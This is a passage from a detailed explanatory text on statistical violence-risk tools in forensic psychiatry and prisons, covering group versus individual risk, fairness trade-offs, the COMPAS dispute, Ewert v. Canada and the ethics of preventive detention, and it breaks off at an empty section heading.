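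Imrey and Dawid demonstrate this with two opposite populations, adapted here to the invented band. Every patient in the first has a 40% risk of violence, while in the second, 40 of every 100 patients are certain to be violent and the rest are certain not to be. If researchers pick two patients at random from either population and follow them up, there is a 16% chance that both are violent, a 48% chance that exactly one is, and a 36% chance that neither is. The chances also match for samples of any other size. Only repeated observations of the same people could reveal the difference, and nobody would release a patient repeatedly to measure how often he is violent.

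A report can therefore fairly say that patients with this score are violent at a rate of about 40%, but not that 40% is a measured property of the man. Imrey and Dawid blame much of the dispute on phrases such as "her risk", which make a group's rate sound like a fact about one person. If the second population is the real one, a clinician who could tell the two types of patient apart would be very valuable, but until someone can, a court has to treat each patient as a 40% risk.

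A patient also belongs to many groups. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in the band moved to staffed hostels and four of them were violent, while 36 of the other 80 were. A man with the same score who is going to a hostel could be given the 40% rate for the whole band or the 20% rate for those who went to hostels. The hostel group resembles him more closely, but with only 20 people its interval runs from 8% to 42%, so the data don't establish that hostels make a difference. Adding his age and diagnosis would shrink the group to two or three people.

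In their reply to the VRAG's developers, Hart, Michie and Cooke quoted Grove and Meehl, who had called the choice of group "a real problem, not a fallacious objection" in an earlier review. They were right, because more data would narrow the interval for each group, but an assessor would still have to decide which group to use.

The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Mossman's two sisters saw the same draws and made no arithmetic errors, but they reached different answers. One treated each jar separately and valued the ticket for Mr B's jar at about 17 cents. The other knew that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, so she used all nine jars to estimate the share in each. Her range for Mr B's jar was 16% to 24%, and she would gladly have bought the ticket for 17 cents.

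### When equally accurate models disagree

Computer scientists call the same problem predictive multiplicity, in which models that are about equally accurate overall give different predictions for the same person. Two models that each misjudge 30 people out of the same 100 are equally accurate whether they misjudge the same 30 and always agree, or misjudge 60 different people between them and disagree about all 60.

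Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, which combines 43 facts about a prisoner. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffending if they returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for any new crime. They built 78 simple points scales that were about equally accurate on the data used to build them, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

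Two of the 78 scales, picked at random, gave a randomly chosen person the same label 91% of the time. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 gave the same label. This is reassuring, because the scales weighted the same facts quite differently. For the remaining 30% or so, mostly people near the threshold, the label depended on which scale the prison service adopted.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the scales assigns, so a prisoner counts as high risk only if all 78 scales rate them as high risk. In a November post, Castillo (2026) summed up the rule as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The rates below come from the paper, and the numbers of people are calculated from those rates.

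| 1,881 people released in 2019 | Typical single scale | Lowest-risk rule | RisCanvi as now used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 31.1% | 84.3% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 70.0% | 70.6% | 55.3% |
| People wrongly flagged | 574 | 371 | 69 |
| Reoffenders missed | 93 | 170 | 460 |

The rule wrongly flags 203 fewer people but misses 77 more reoffenders, or about 2.6 fewer false positives for each extra missed case. Balanced accuracy hardly changes because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Someone who considers a missed case four times as bad as a false positive, the ratio implied by a 20% threshold, should prefer the single scale. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the rule makes the public less safe. They defend it with the legal principle that doubt should favour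 the accused, and point out that prisoners can rarely see how a scale works, let alone show that an equally good one would have rated them lower.

Part of the improvement in false positives may come from the data used to build the scales rather than from multiplicity. More than half the people in those data had reoffended, compared with 29% of those in the test, because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after recent releases. Scales built on such data will tend to flag too many people, so any rule that flags fewer will look good. Raising the threshold of one scale might have reduced false positives about as much. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with combining the scales' predictions, choosing a scale at random and taking the highest risk, but those comparisons don't show whether it would have.

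A forensic service could use the idea without adopting the rule. If two validated tools give a patient similar risks, it doesn't matter which one the service uses. If they give 12% and 30%, the service should report both figures to the tribunal, because either one alone would seem more reliable than it is.

### Telling a court

The wording of a risk can change a decision even when the number stays the same. In an experiment published in 2000, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a patient called Mr Jones. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, compared with 21% when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. Readers seem to picture 20 attackers when the risk is given as 20 out of 100, but to think of 20% more abstractly.

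Neither wording is neutral, but frequencies have an advantage for a tribunal because they make it obvious that the number comes from a group. A writer can limit the distortion by also stating how many of the 100 were not violent and giving the percentage beside the count. Decimal places are best left out, because reporting a risk of 40.1% suggests more precision than a range of 31% to 50% supports.

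Labels are much less informative than numbers. A judge who reads "high" may think it means more likely than not, but among people rated moderate or high risk, the rate of violence ranged from 27% to 60% even in the middle half of the samples that Fazel and colleagues reviewed in 2012. Legal language has the same weakness. Several American states detain sexual offenders after their sentences end if they are "likely" to offend again, and Mossman notes that courts disagree about what probability that word implies.

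A risk label also hides the psychiatrist's threshold for applying it, so the tribunal may not notice that the psychiatrist has already decided how much risk is too much.

### When clinicians override a score

Every tool leaves out facts that might matter. For example, a patient with a high score may since have had a stroke that left him unable to walk. Imrey and Dawid give physical incapacity and brain lesions as examples of knowledge that few people would want a statistical assessment to exclude. Allowing such exceptions is difficult because clinicians can find something special about almost anyone.

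Researchers have studied overrides most in sexual offenders. A 2009 review by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which assessors could adjust these offenders' scores using their own judgement, and in all three the adjusted ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original scores. Mossman concludes that anyone who wants to adjust an actuarial estimate should have to prove that such adjustments improve on it. Results for forensic patients are a little more favourable. In the Dutch START study, the clinician's final judgement added predictive value beyond historical factors over six months.

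A service can test its clinicians' overrides only if it records each original score and the reason for changing it. Suppose that clinicians take 25 patients from the 40% band and rate them low risk. If ten of the 25 are later violent, the clinicians did no better than picking names at random. If only three are, the clinicians probably noticed something that the score did not reflect.

Keeping the original score also carries a risk. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of several cases in which staff had lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and justified the change, but prosecutors quoted the original score when opposing parole. *Requirement 3*, part of the guidance on these tools from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how people may trust a figure because a machine produced it or ignore it in favour of their own opinion. Staff who change a score should therefore report both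 versions together, with the reason for the change, to make it harder to quote one without the other.

### A score written into law: Virginia

Virginia went further and put a score in its statute on sexually violent predators, the legal term for sexual offenders whom the state may confine after their prison sentences because of the risk they pose. In 2004 the law set a cut-off of four on the RRASOR scale. In 2006 it changed to five on the Static-99, a ten-item scale scored from 0 to 12. LegiScan's *VA SB267* (2018) shows that by the time the legislature came to replace the rule, a score of four was enough for certain offences against children under 13.

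According to The Washington Times (2011), a score of five made a prisoner eligible for an expert evaluation and a committee review before any detention, while those who scored lower went free at the end of their sentences. The newspaper also reported that spending on the programme had risen from $2.7 million in 2004 to $24.4 million a year, largely because of changes in the standards for commitment.

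A single point separated the two outcomes, and the evidence for treating scores of four and five differently depends on the statistical method. Imrey and Dawid analyse the data used to develop the Static-99. When each score is analysed separately, their intervals for the reoffending rate are 30% to 43% for a score of four and 31% to 50% for a score of five, so the first lies almost entirely within the second. If the analysis assumes a steady trend across all the scores, the intervals become 28% to 35% and 37% to 46%, which do not overlap. Neither method can show that detention should become possible at five rather than at four or six.

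Changing the instrument also changed who was at risk of detention. A man named Squire had scored one on the RRASOR and left prison in 2004. He returned to prison after a later conviction for attempted breaking and entering, and the state could assess him again, this time under the Static-99 rule. Judge Sharrett rejected his argument that the old score gave him a right to liberty.

The *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* by JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, found that the fixed score stopped professionals from reviewing some high-risk offenders. It also found that naming one instrument in the law made the state likely to keep using it after better ones appeared. The review recommended removing both the instrument and the score from the law.

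Virginia did so in 2018. Under the present Virginia Code, officials use "an evidence-based assessment protocol" to identify prisoners who appear to meet the legal definition of a sexually violent predator. The protocol still includes a revised Static-99, together with factors that may raise or lower concern about a prisoner. Officials can now update the tool without a new law and look more closely at a man who scores four. But a threshold in a protocol is also easier to change without outsiders noticing than the cut-off in the old statute, which was public and could be changed only by a vote of the legislature.

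### A model paragraph

For the man in the invented band, a report might read:

> "Mr C's score places him with 100 earlier patients from medium secure hospitals. Within a year of discharge, 40 of them were violent according to staff or police records, and 60 were not. Given the size of the group, the true rate for patients with this score could plausibly be between 31% and 50%. The score cannot show whether Mr C is more or less dangerous than the others in the group. He will move to a staffed hostel. Four of the 20 patients who did so were violent, but 20 patients are too few to justify lowering the figure. A second tool, tested on similar patients for the same outcome and period, gives 30%. We have not changed either result. It is for the tribunal to decide whether a risk of this size justifies further detention."

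## Checking whether a tool is fair to different groups

A tool's risk estimates can be accurate for patients overall but wrong for a particular group. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of violence, and 200 of them become violent, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But only 12 of the 120 women in the sample become violent, which means the tool's estimate for women is twice their actual rate of 10%. Anyone who checks only the overall figures will miss this error.

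Researchers look for such errors by comparing a tool's results in different groups, but they disagree about which results should match. A tool that passes one test of fairness will usually fail another, and better design can't remove the conflict.

### Three tests

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the fairness tests that have dominated the debate. In the table, *Y* is 1 for a patient who becomes violent and 0 for one who does not, *S* is the patient's score, *F* is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 otherwise, and A and B are two groups.

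| Test | What must match in the two groups | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal calibration | The rate of violence among patients with the same score | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A)=P(Y=1 \mid S=s, B)$ for every score *s* |
| Equal positive predictive value | The rate of violence among flagged patients | $P(Y=1 \mid F=1, A)=P(Y=1 \mid F=1, B)$ |
| Equal error rates | The share of non-violent patients whom the tool flags, and the share of violent patients whom it misses | $P(F=1 \mid Y=0, A)=P(F=1 \mid Y=0, B)$ and $P(F=0 \mid Y=1, A)=P(F=0 \mid Y=1, B)$ |

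Equal calibration in this sense requires only that people with the same score have the same real rate of violence in each group, even if that rate differs from the stated percentage. A tool that gives a risk of 80% passes if the real rate is 17% in both groups. A court also needs the percentage to be accurate.

Equal calibration also doesn't guarantee equal positive predictive value. Suppose a tool flags patients who score either 20% or 40%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If half the flagged patients in group A score 40%, then 30% of that group's flagged patients will be violent. If only a fifth of the flagged patients in group B score 40%, then 24% of them will be violent.

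Some researchers use another test, statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it difficult to justify for predicting reoffending, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

### Why the tests conflict

Suppose a tool is used on two invented groups of 1,200 patients each, with base rates of violence of 20% and 10%. Its positive predictive value (30%) and sensitivity (50%) are the same in both groups.

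| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Become violent | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged and violent | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, not violent | 280 | 140 |
| Do not become violent | 960 | 1,080 |
| False positive rate | 29% | 13% |

Flagged patients are equally likely to become violent in either group, and the tool flags the same share of violent patients in each. Yet a patient who would never have hurt anyone is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

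The general formula takes three steps. In a group of *N* patients with base rate *p*, the number of violent patients is *Np*. The tool flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR), which gives *Np* × TPR correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value; at 30%, that is seven false flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the false flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) patients who do not become violent gives the false positive rate (FPR):

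$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If the last two terms are the same in both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ.

A service could insist on equal error rates instead. With 50% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups, 38% of the flagged patients in group A would be violent, but only 22% of those in group B. Flagged patients in group B could then complain that they were detained just as those in group A were, although they were much less likely to be violent.

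Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that scores have the same problem even if nobody sets a threshold. They required the scores to be accurate percentages in each group. They also required violent patients to have the same average score in both groups, and non-violent patients likewise. Let *v* be the average score of the violent patients and *h* that of the others. If the scores are accurate, the average over everyone equals the base rate:

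$$pv + (1-p)h = p \quad\text{so}\quad h = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-v)$$

If violent patients average 30% in both groups, the others average 17.5% in the group with a 20% base rate and 7.8% in the group with a 10% base rate. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with violent patients averaging 100% and the others zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of psychiatrists who write down percentages.

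### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated low-risk.

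Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whether they were Black or white. Other researchers showed that the scores were equally well calibrated for both races. Chouldechova confirmed both sides' findings in data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so the tests had to conflict. With those rates, the formula would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the positive predictive value and sensitivity were the same for both groups. Most of the remaining gap comes from the tool's higher sensitivity among Black defendants.

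Chouldechova then calculated how unequal error rates affect the penalties people receive. If a flag leads to a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in the two groups is the extra length multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the invented example, if a flag meant six more months in hospital, non-violent patients in group A would stay about a month longer on average than those in group B. If a flag leads to help instead, the tool may be unfair to people who miss out on that help.

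Calibration within each group seems indispensable when a tribunal is given a percentage. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without it, the decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B went on to be violent, a tool that gave everyone their group's rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 15% would flag all of group A and none of group B. A service should therefore publish error rates for each group alongside calibration, and state which differences it has decided to accept.

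### *Ewert v. Canada*

The most important court case on the fairness of forensic tools was about a simpler problem, the authorities' failure to check. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began filing complaints that the prison service was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada decided his case 18 years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), when he had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons.

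He challenged five instruments:

- the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which measures psychopathy but which assessors also use to predict reoffending
- the VRAG
- the SORAG, the related scale for sex offenders
- the Static-99
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which clinicians use in planning treatment

The prison service had considered results from some of them when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

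At the trial in 2015, Ewert's expert was Stephen Hart, who co-wrote the HCR-20 and had criticised applying group rates to individuals. Hart testified that the tools, developed mostly on non-Indigenous people, were more likely than not to work differently to some degree for Indigenous people. He could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. A study from 2013 suggested that the PCL-R did predict reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government called Marnie Rice, who had helped to develop the VRAG. She testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. Each expert had a professional interest in one kind of tool. The judge preferred Hart's evidence.

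The judge also found that the service had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these five tools. It had studied other tools because of the same concern and had stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. In its replies to Ewert's complaints, the service had admitted that questions remained. It had promised to get an outside opinion but never did, and in 2005 it closed his complaint because a review was under way. Courts cited that review when they dismissed his first challenge as premature, but at the trial ten years later there was no evidence that the service had finished it.

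### The breach and the failed Charter claims

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the service had breached this duty. The government argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that "accurate" did not apply to actuarial scores, which could only predict well or badly. The majority replied that, for such scores, the duty meant relying on ones that predict well. The government had also praised the tools as objective and scientifically testable, and the majority treated this as a further reason to test them.

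It was enough for Ewert to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and had not checked them, although research was feasible. He did not have to prove that the tools were biased. The majority also relied on a provision that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people, which they took to mean that treating everyone identically is not always fair. They added that a tool that works badly for one group might underestimate the risk that group's members pose and so endanger the public.

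All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*. To show that the tools deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them for Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with public safety. To succeed on equality, he needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous people's risk. Hart's testimony established neither. This puts prisoners in an awkward position, because the service had failed to do the research that could prove a Charter claim.

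Two judges would have dismissed the whole appeal. They read the statute as covering facts such as age and criminal record, and thought prisoners should challenge assessment methods through judicial review of particular decisions.

Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, which did not overturn any decision about him or prohibit the tools. To keep using them, the service had to at least study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and to change or stop its use of them if the results required it. The court was interpreting a statute on federal prisons, so its ruling does not directly bind forensic hospitals. But a hospital that used the VRAG on Indigenous patients without checking whether it worked differently for them would be open to the same criticism.

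### What the prison service has done since

Six years after the ruling, Canada's prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, found little progress. Its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) says the service had still not responded publicly to the judgment. The service had signed an agreement with the University of Regina, where Indigenous-led researchers had proposed how to build a new tool, but it had no concrete plan to build one. It was still using the existing tools and insisting that they were valid enough.

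The *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) is the Correctional Service of Canada's own account of its work in 2023–24. The service had retested the Custody Rating Scale, which helps to set a new prisoner's security level, with advice from a panel of outside academics. The service reports that the scale predicts outcomes for Indigenous men and women as well as for other groups of prisoners. The service was also developing guidance to help staff take account of Indigenous people's social history, and setting up an advisory circle of Indigenous elders, researchers and community leaders.

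The Custody Rating Scale, however, was not one of the five tools in the case, and the overview describes no new study by the service of any of those five. Leitch points out in *The Constitutionality of Classification* that some of the scale's 12 items do not predict anything useful, particularly for Indigenous prisoners, even if the total has some value. Indigenous Watchdog reports a class action alleging that the scale's continued use is deliberate racial discrimination.

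Lack of data cannot fully explain the delay. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023), a study of another of its tools, used records on 24,972 men, 4,850 of them Indigenous, who were followed for three years after release. It measured how strongly scores were related to a return to custody for any offence, using AUCs and a measure of association, neither of which can show whether a score overstates Indigenous men's risk.

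In 2021 BC Corrections, British Columbia's provincial prison and probation service, began giving its tools letter grades for how well they predict reoffending by Indigenous people. Its general tool did well, but its tools for partner violence and sexual offending had not been studied enough.

### Accuracy by ethnicity

The fullest evidence on the question Hart could not answer comes from *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), a review by Olver, Stockdale and colleagues that the prison service commissioned. It covers 91 studies of 22 tools. According to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's summary, most of the tools predicted outcomes for Indigenous people at least acceptably, but most also predicted them less well than for other people. Two of the prison service's own tools were among the worst. An earlier government review, Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t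 Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, also concluded that the main risk factors and common scales predict reoffending by Indigenous offenders.

So the tools work to some extent, as Rice said, but they work differently for Indigenous people, as Hart said. Neither finding shows that the tools exaggerate Indigenous people's risk, which was Ewert's main concern. Weaker prediction usually produces errors in both directions. Suppose a tool estimates a risk of 10% for low scorers and 30% for high scorers, but the real rates in one group are 15% and 25%. The tool understates the risk of that group's low scorers and overstates the risk of its high scorers, yet its average estimate for the group may be exactly right. Only a calibration study can show whether the tool overestimates the risk of the group as a whole.

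Olver and colleagues found that fixed factors, such as past convictions, had the weakest validity for Indigenous people and the greatest potential for racial bias. They urged services to add measures of factors that can change. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 rank forensic patients about as well as all 20 items do, but that result is for patients in general. A service that rated only the historical items to save time might be relying on those that are least valid for its Indigenous patients.

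For forensic patients, the evidence is much thinner. Ogonah and colleagues give one result for each study, averaged over all its patients:

| Country | Tool and outcome | Patients | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | HCR-20, violence | 671 | 0.68 (0.61–0.74) |
| Britain | VRAG, violence | 320 | 0.74 (0.64–0.82) |
| Canada | HCR-20, violence | 100 | 0.70 (0.56–0.81) |
| Canada | Static-99, violence | 228 | 0.65 (0.54–0.76) |
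| Australia | HCR-20, violence | 116 | 0.68 (0.56–0.79) |
| Australia | HCR-20, violence | 100 | 0.77 (0.68–0.86) |
| United States | HCR-20, any reoffending | 131 | 0.71 (0.61–0.79) |

The review's main results do not separate ethnic groups, so they cannot show whether the HCR-20 works as well for Black patients in Britain or the United States, or for Aboriginal patients in Australia, as it does for white patients. Evidence on calibration by ethnicity is even scarcer, because only one of the 50 studies reported calibration at all.

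Splitting these samples by group would seldom help. In a hypothetical study of 600 patients, 60 belong to a minority group and seven of those become violent. If the tool's AUC among those 60 is 0.70, the confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.93, or from worse than chance to excellent. Hospitals would have to pool records over many years, or across countries, to learn much.

Australian researchers have raised the same objection as Ewert. *Violence risk instruments may be culturally unsafe for use with Indigenous patients* argues that existing tools may not reflect Indigenous Australians' lives, and that researchers need to find out whether risk factors differ between cultures. Some years ago, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Assessment of the risk of reoffending by Indigenous male violent and sexual offenders* reported that assessors saw many Indigenous offenders but knew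 of no tool designed for them, so they had to use imported ones.

### Women

Women make up roughly 5% to 18% of forensic patients in Europe, but little research has focused on them. In the review by Ogonah and colleagues, 22 of the 47 studies that gave patients' sex recruited only men. Two recruited only women, both in the Netherlands, with 71 and 45 patients. The review cites a 12% rate of violence after discharge for forensic patients generally. At that rate, the two studies together would have included about 14 women who were violent after discharge.

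In those small samples, AUCs for the HCR-20, the PCL-R and the START were typically lower than in the mostly male samples. Two other studies reported results for men and women separately and found no clear evidence that splitting the sample improved prediction. The reviewers suggest that the tools may miss factors that matter more for women, such as partner violence, sex work, early pregnancy and self-harm. That is plausible, but adding the HCR-20's supplement for women did not improve its accuracy.

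Sex also shows why ignoring which group a person belongs to can be unfair. In FoVOx, being female multiplies the hazard of violent offending by 0.43. Mr B, the invented patient with an 11% risk, would have a risk of about 5% if he were a woman with the same record. If the developers removed sex from the formula, her estimated risk would be close to his, because most of the patients are men. That estimate would be about twice as high as it should be.

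### Whether the difference in base rates is real

Every version of the impossibility result starts from unequal base rates, so a great deal depends on whether recorded rates measure behaviour.

There are good reasons to expect some real differences in rates of violence between groups. Palo Alto University's *Cultural Context Important for Violence Risk Assessment in Australian Aboriginal Offenders* cites research finding more substance misuse, psychological distress, trauma and physical illness among Aboriginal Australians, and more contact with child protection agencies. If these factors contribute to violence, a group that experiences more of them will probably be more violent, for reasons unrelated to culture or race. A tool whose results did not reflect this difference would do less to protect victims, who are often the patients' own relatives.

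There are equally good reasons to distrust the records. The same source reports that Aboriginal offenders are more likely than other offenders to have had previous police contact and to be sentenced to custody. At the time, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were 2.5% of Australia's population but 27% of adults in custody. Convictions depend on what police and courts do as well as on what patients do, so closer policing of one group raises both its recorded base rate and its members' scores.

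Biased records can also make a fair tool fail a fairness test. In this invented example, two groups are equally violent and the tool treats them identically, but violent patients in group A are twice as likely to be convicted as those in group B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Become violent | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and violent | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged, not violent | 200 | 200 |
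| Chance of conviction if violent | 60% | 30% |
| Flagged and convicted | 36 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value for violence | 23% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value for conviction | 14% | 7% |

An analyst who had only conviction data would think that a flag was twice as strong a sign of violence in group A as in group B. The obvious correction, raising group A's scores relative to group B's, would make the tool unfair to the people the police were already watching more closely.

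Health and prison services can also distort the base rate. If courts send members of one group to secure hospitals for less serious behaviour, that group's patients will be less dangerous on average, and its base rate after discharge may be misleadingly low. In *From risky individuals to risky systems*, Crocker and Leclair (2025) argue that institutions and inequality can also create real risk, through insecure housing, punitive laws or exclusion from ordinary life. They analysed the most-cited research in forensic mental health and found almost no work on such causes. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how much of any group's violence these causes explain.

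The two cases can occur together. Discrimination can leave a group poorer and more traumatised, which raises its real rate of violence, while the police also record a larger share of that violence. Researchers could separate the effects by asking patients and people who know them about violence, then comparing the gap between groups in these reports with the gap in convictions. If one group's conviction rate is twice the other's but its rate of violence reported in interviews is only 1.2 times as high, most of the difference in convictions comes from how violence is recorded. Few studies of forensic patients have used such interviews, so the question is mostly open.

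### Remedies and their costs

**Dropping a variable.** Tools rarely include ethnicity, so critics focus on items that partly stand in for it. The Office of the Correctional Investigator objects to heavy reliance on age at first admission to federal prison, sentence length and number of convictions, which it traces to the effects of colonisation. Leitch's argument is strong when an item predicts nothing for a group, because removing it does little harm. Removing a predictive item makes the tool less accurate, and other items may carry the same information. For example, OxRec, a tool for prisoners, uses neighbourhood and income, which can both be related to ethnicity.

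Leaving group membership out of a model can reverse the apparent effect of another factor. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) gives income as an example. Women on average earn less than men and reoffend less, so a model that leaves out sex could link high income to more reoffending, although within each sex high income probably goes with less.

A more careful approach is to test each item for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same underlying risk tend to get different ratings because of their group. For example, patients from a remote community with no jobs might get higher ratings on an unemployment item than other patients with the same underlying risk. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) applies this method to two tools used with Indigenous and non-Indigenous men in Quebec's prisons and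 probation service.

**Separate norms and recalibration.** Developers can keep the scores and publish a different rate for each group, or re-estimate the probabilities from each group's own outcomes. This fixes unequal calibration directly, but it requires follow-up data on enough patients in every group, and if the outcome is convictions, the percentages can reflect unequal policing. It also means telling two patients with the same score that their risks differ because of their ethnicity, which many people would call discrimination even if the figures were right. It is also not always clear which norms apply to a patient. In *Ewert*, Hart testified that people identify themselves as members of a cultural group and adopt other cultures to differing degrees.

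**Different thresholds.** A service can bring the groups' false positive rates closer by setting a higher risk threshold for group A than for group B. But if it detains patients in group A from 30% and those in group B from 20%, it is treating a missed case as 2.3 times as bad as a false positive in group A and four times as bad in group B. A group B patient detained at 25% will object that an equally dangerous patient in group A went home. Some of the extra victims will probably be relatives and neighbours of the released patients, so much of the harm may fall on the group the policy was meant to help. The argument for different thresholds is stronger when a flag leads to an offer of support rather than detention.

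Interviews with patients, relatives and staff would reduce the distortion that comes from measuring violence by convictions, which the other remedies leave in place or make worse. Interviews are slow and expensive, and people who have reason to fear the authorities may be the least willing to answer. But a service could start with a sample of discharged patients from each group, to learn how inaccurate convictions are as a measure of violence before using them to recalibrate a tool.

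The Correctional Investigator wants Indigenous people to lead the design of new tools, with risk factors drawn from their own social history. None of the 22 tools in Olver and colleagues' review included culturally specific factors. Building such a tool would take years, and it would need the same tests as any other tool before anyone could say it predicted better.

Until then, a service could stop using its existing tools for Indigenous people, as the Canadian service once did with other tools. Staff would still have to make the decisions, and their judgement may be no fairer. Canada's Auditor General found in 2022 that staff were more likely to override the Custody Rating Scale to place Indigenous prisoners in higher security, and less likely to move them down to minimum security, than they were with other prisoners. The audit doesn't show that the overrides were wrong, but it is a reason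 to compare staff decisions across ethnic groups before assuming that removing a score would help.

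## Deciding what a score may justify

Even if a tool predicted equally well for every group, a patient could object that nobody should lose their liberty over something they have not done. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what entitles the state to detain people and on what staff want the score for, so more data cannot settle it. For example, a risk too low to justify another year on a locked ward may be high enough to justify a weekly visit from a nurse.

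### Detaining people for what they might do

*Neither Desert nor Disease* (Morse, 1999) describes two generally accepted grounds for locking someone up: they have culpably committed a crime, or they are not responsible for the danger they pose. Neither ground covers detaining a responsible person who has done no wrong, purely to prevent a crime.

Forensic patients seem to come under the second ground, but a patient's illness can subside while his statistical risk remains high. Suppose a patient stabbed a neighbour because he believed the man was poisoning him. Six years later, medication has ended the delusion and he understands what he did. If he attacked someone now, he would be as responsible as anybody else. He still has a high score because of his record, and if that score keeps him in hospital, the state is detaining a responsible person for a crime he has not yet committed. Warnemyr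 reads Swedish law as allowing this, because a patient who no longer needs treatment can be kept in compulsory care for the risk alone.

A defender of detention can answer that the man is well only because he takes his medication, so his illness still explains the danger. That is true of some patients, but it is mainly a reason to make sure they take their medication, which a community team may be able to do.

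In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Douglas (2019) asks why people who object to preventive detention accept quarantine. Health officials may confine a traveller exposed to a dangerous infection to protect others, even though she has done nothing to deserve it. One answer is that preventive detention shows a lack of respect. A person who might commit a crime can still decide not to, so the state should reason with him instead of caging him like an animal. Quarantine differs because an infection can spread whatever the carrier decides.

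Douglas replies that governments often restrain people physically without insulting them. For example, a barrier down the middle of a motorway stops drivers just as it would stop cattle. A hospital that combines detention with talking therapy plainly regards the patient as someone who can respond to reasons. Acting on a prediction of wrongdoing cannot always be disrespectful either, because tax inspectors do not disrespect the very rich by checking them more often than other people.

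These replies establish less than they seem to. Douglas argues only that preventive detention is not *always* worse than quarantine in some respect, accepts that it may typically be worse, and excludes psychiatric commitment from the argument. The comparison has two further weaknesses for forensic patients. Quarantine usually ends within weeks or after a negative test, but no test can show that a patient has stopped being dangerous. Quarantine also requires no earlier offence, so applying the comparison literally would let the state detain people who have never hurt anyone.

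The comparison is more useful for working out what the state owes the people it detains. If the state confines them for everyone else's benefit, it should do so in the least harmful way and treat the condition that makes them dangerous. Some philosophers think it should also compensate them. Some writers on mental health law defend a similar principle of reciprocity, under which the state may take away a patient's liberty for treatment only if it provides adequate treatment. By that standard, Sweden wrongs patients who are ready for outpatient care in their doctors' view but stay in hospital because a municipality has not found them a home.

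The forensic psychiatrist Maden also sees a parallel with infection control, according to *Violent Offenders. Appraising and Managing Risk*, a review of three books. But he would let "psychopaths" choose prison over hospital. Many would then serve a sentence based on what they deserved and be released fairly soon.

### The charge of discrimination

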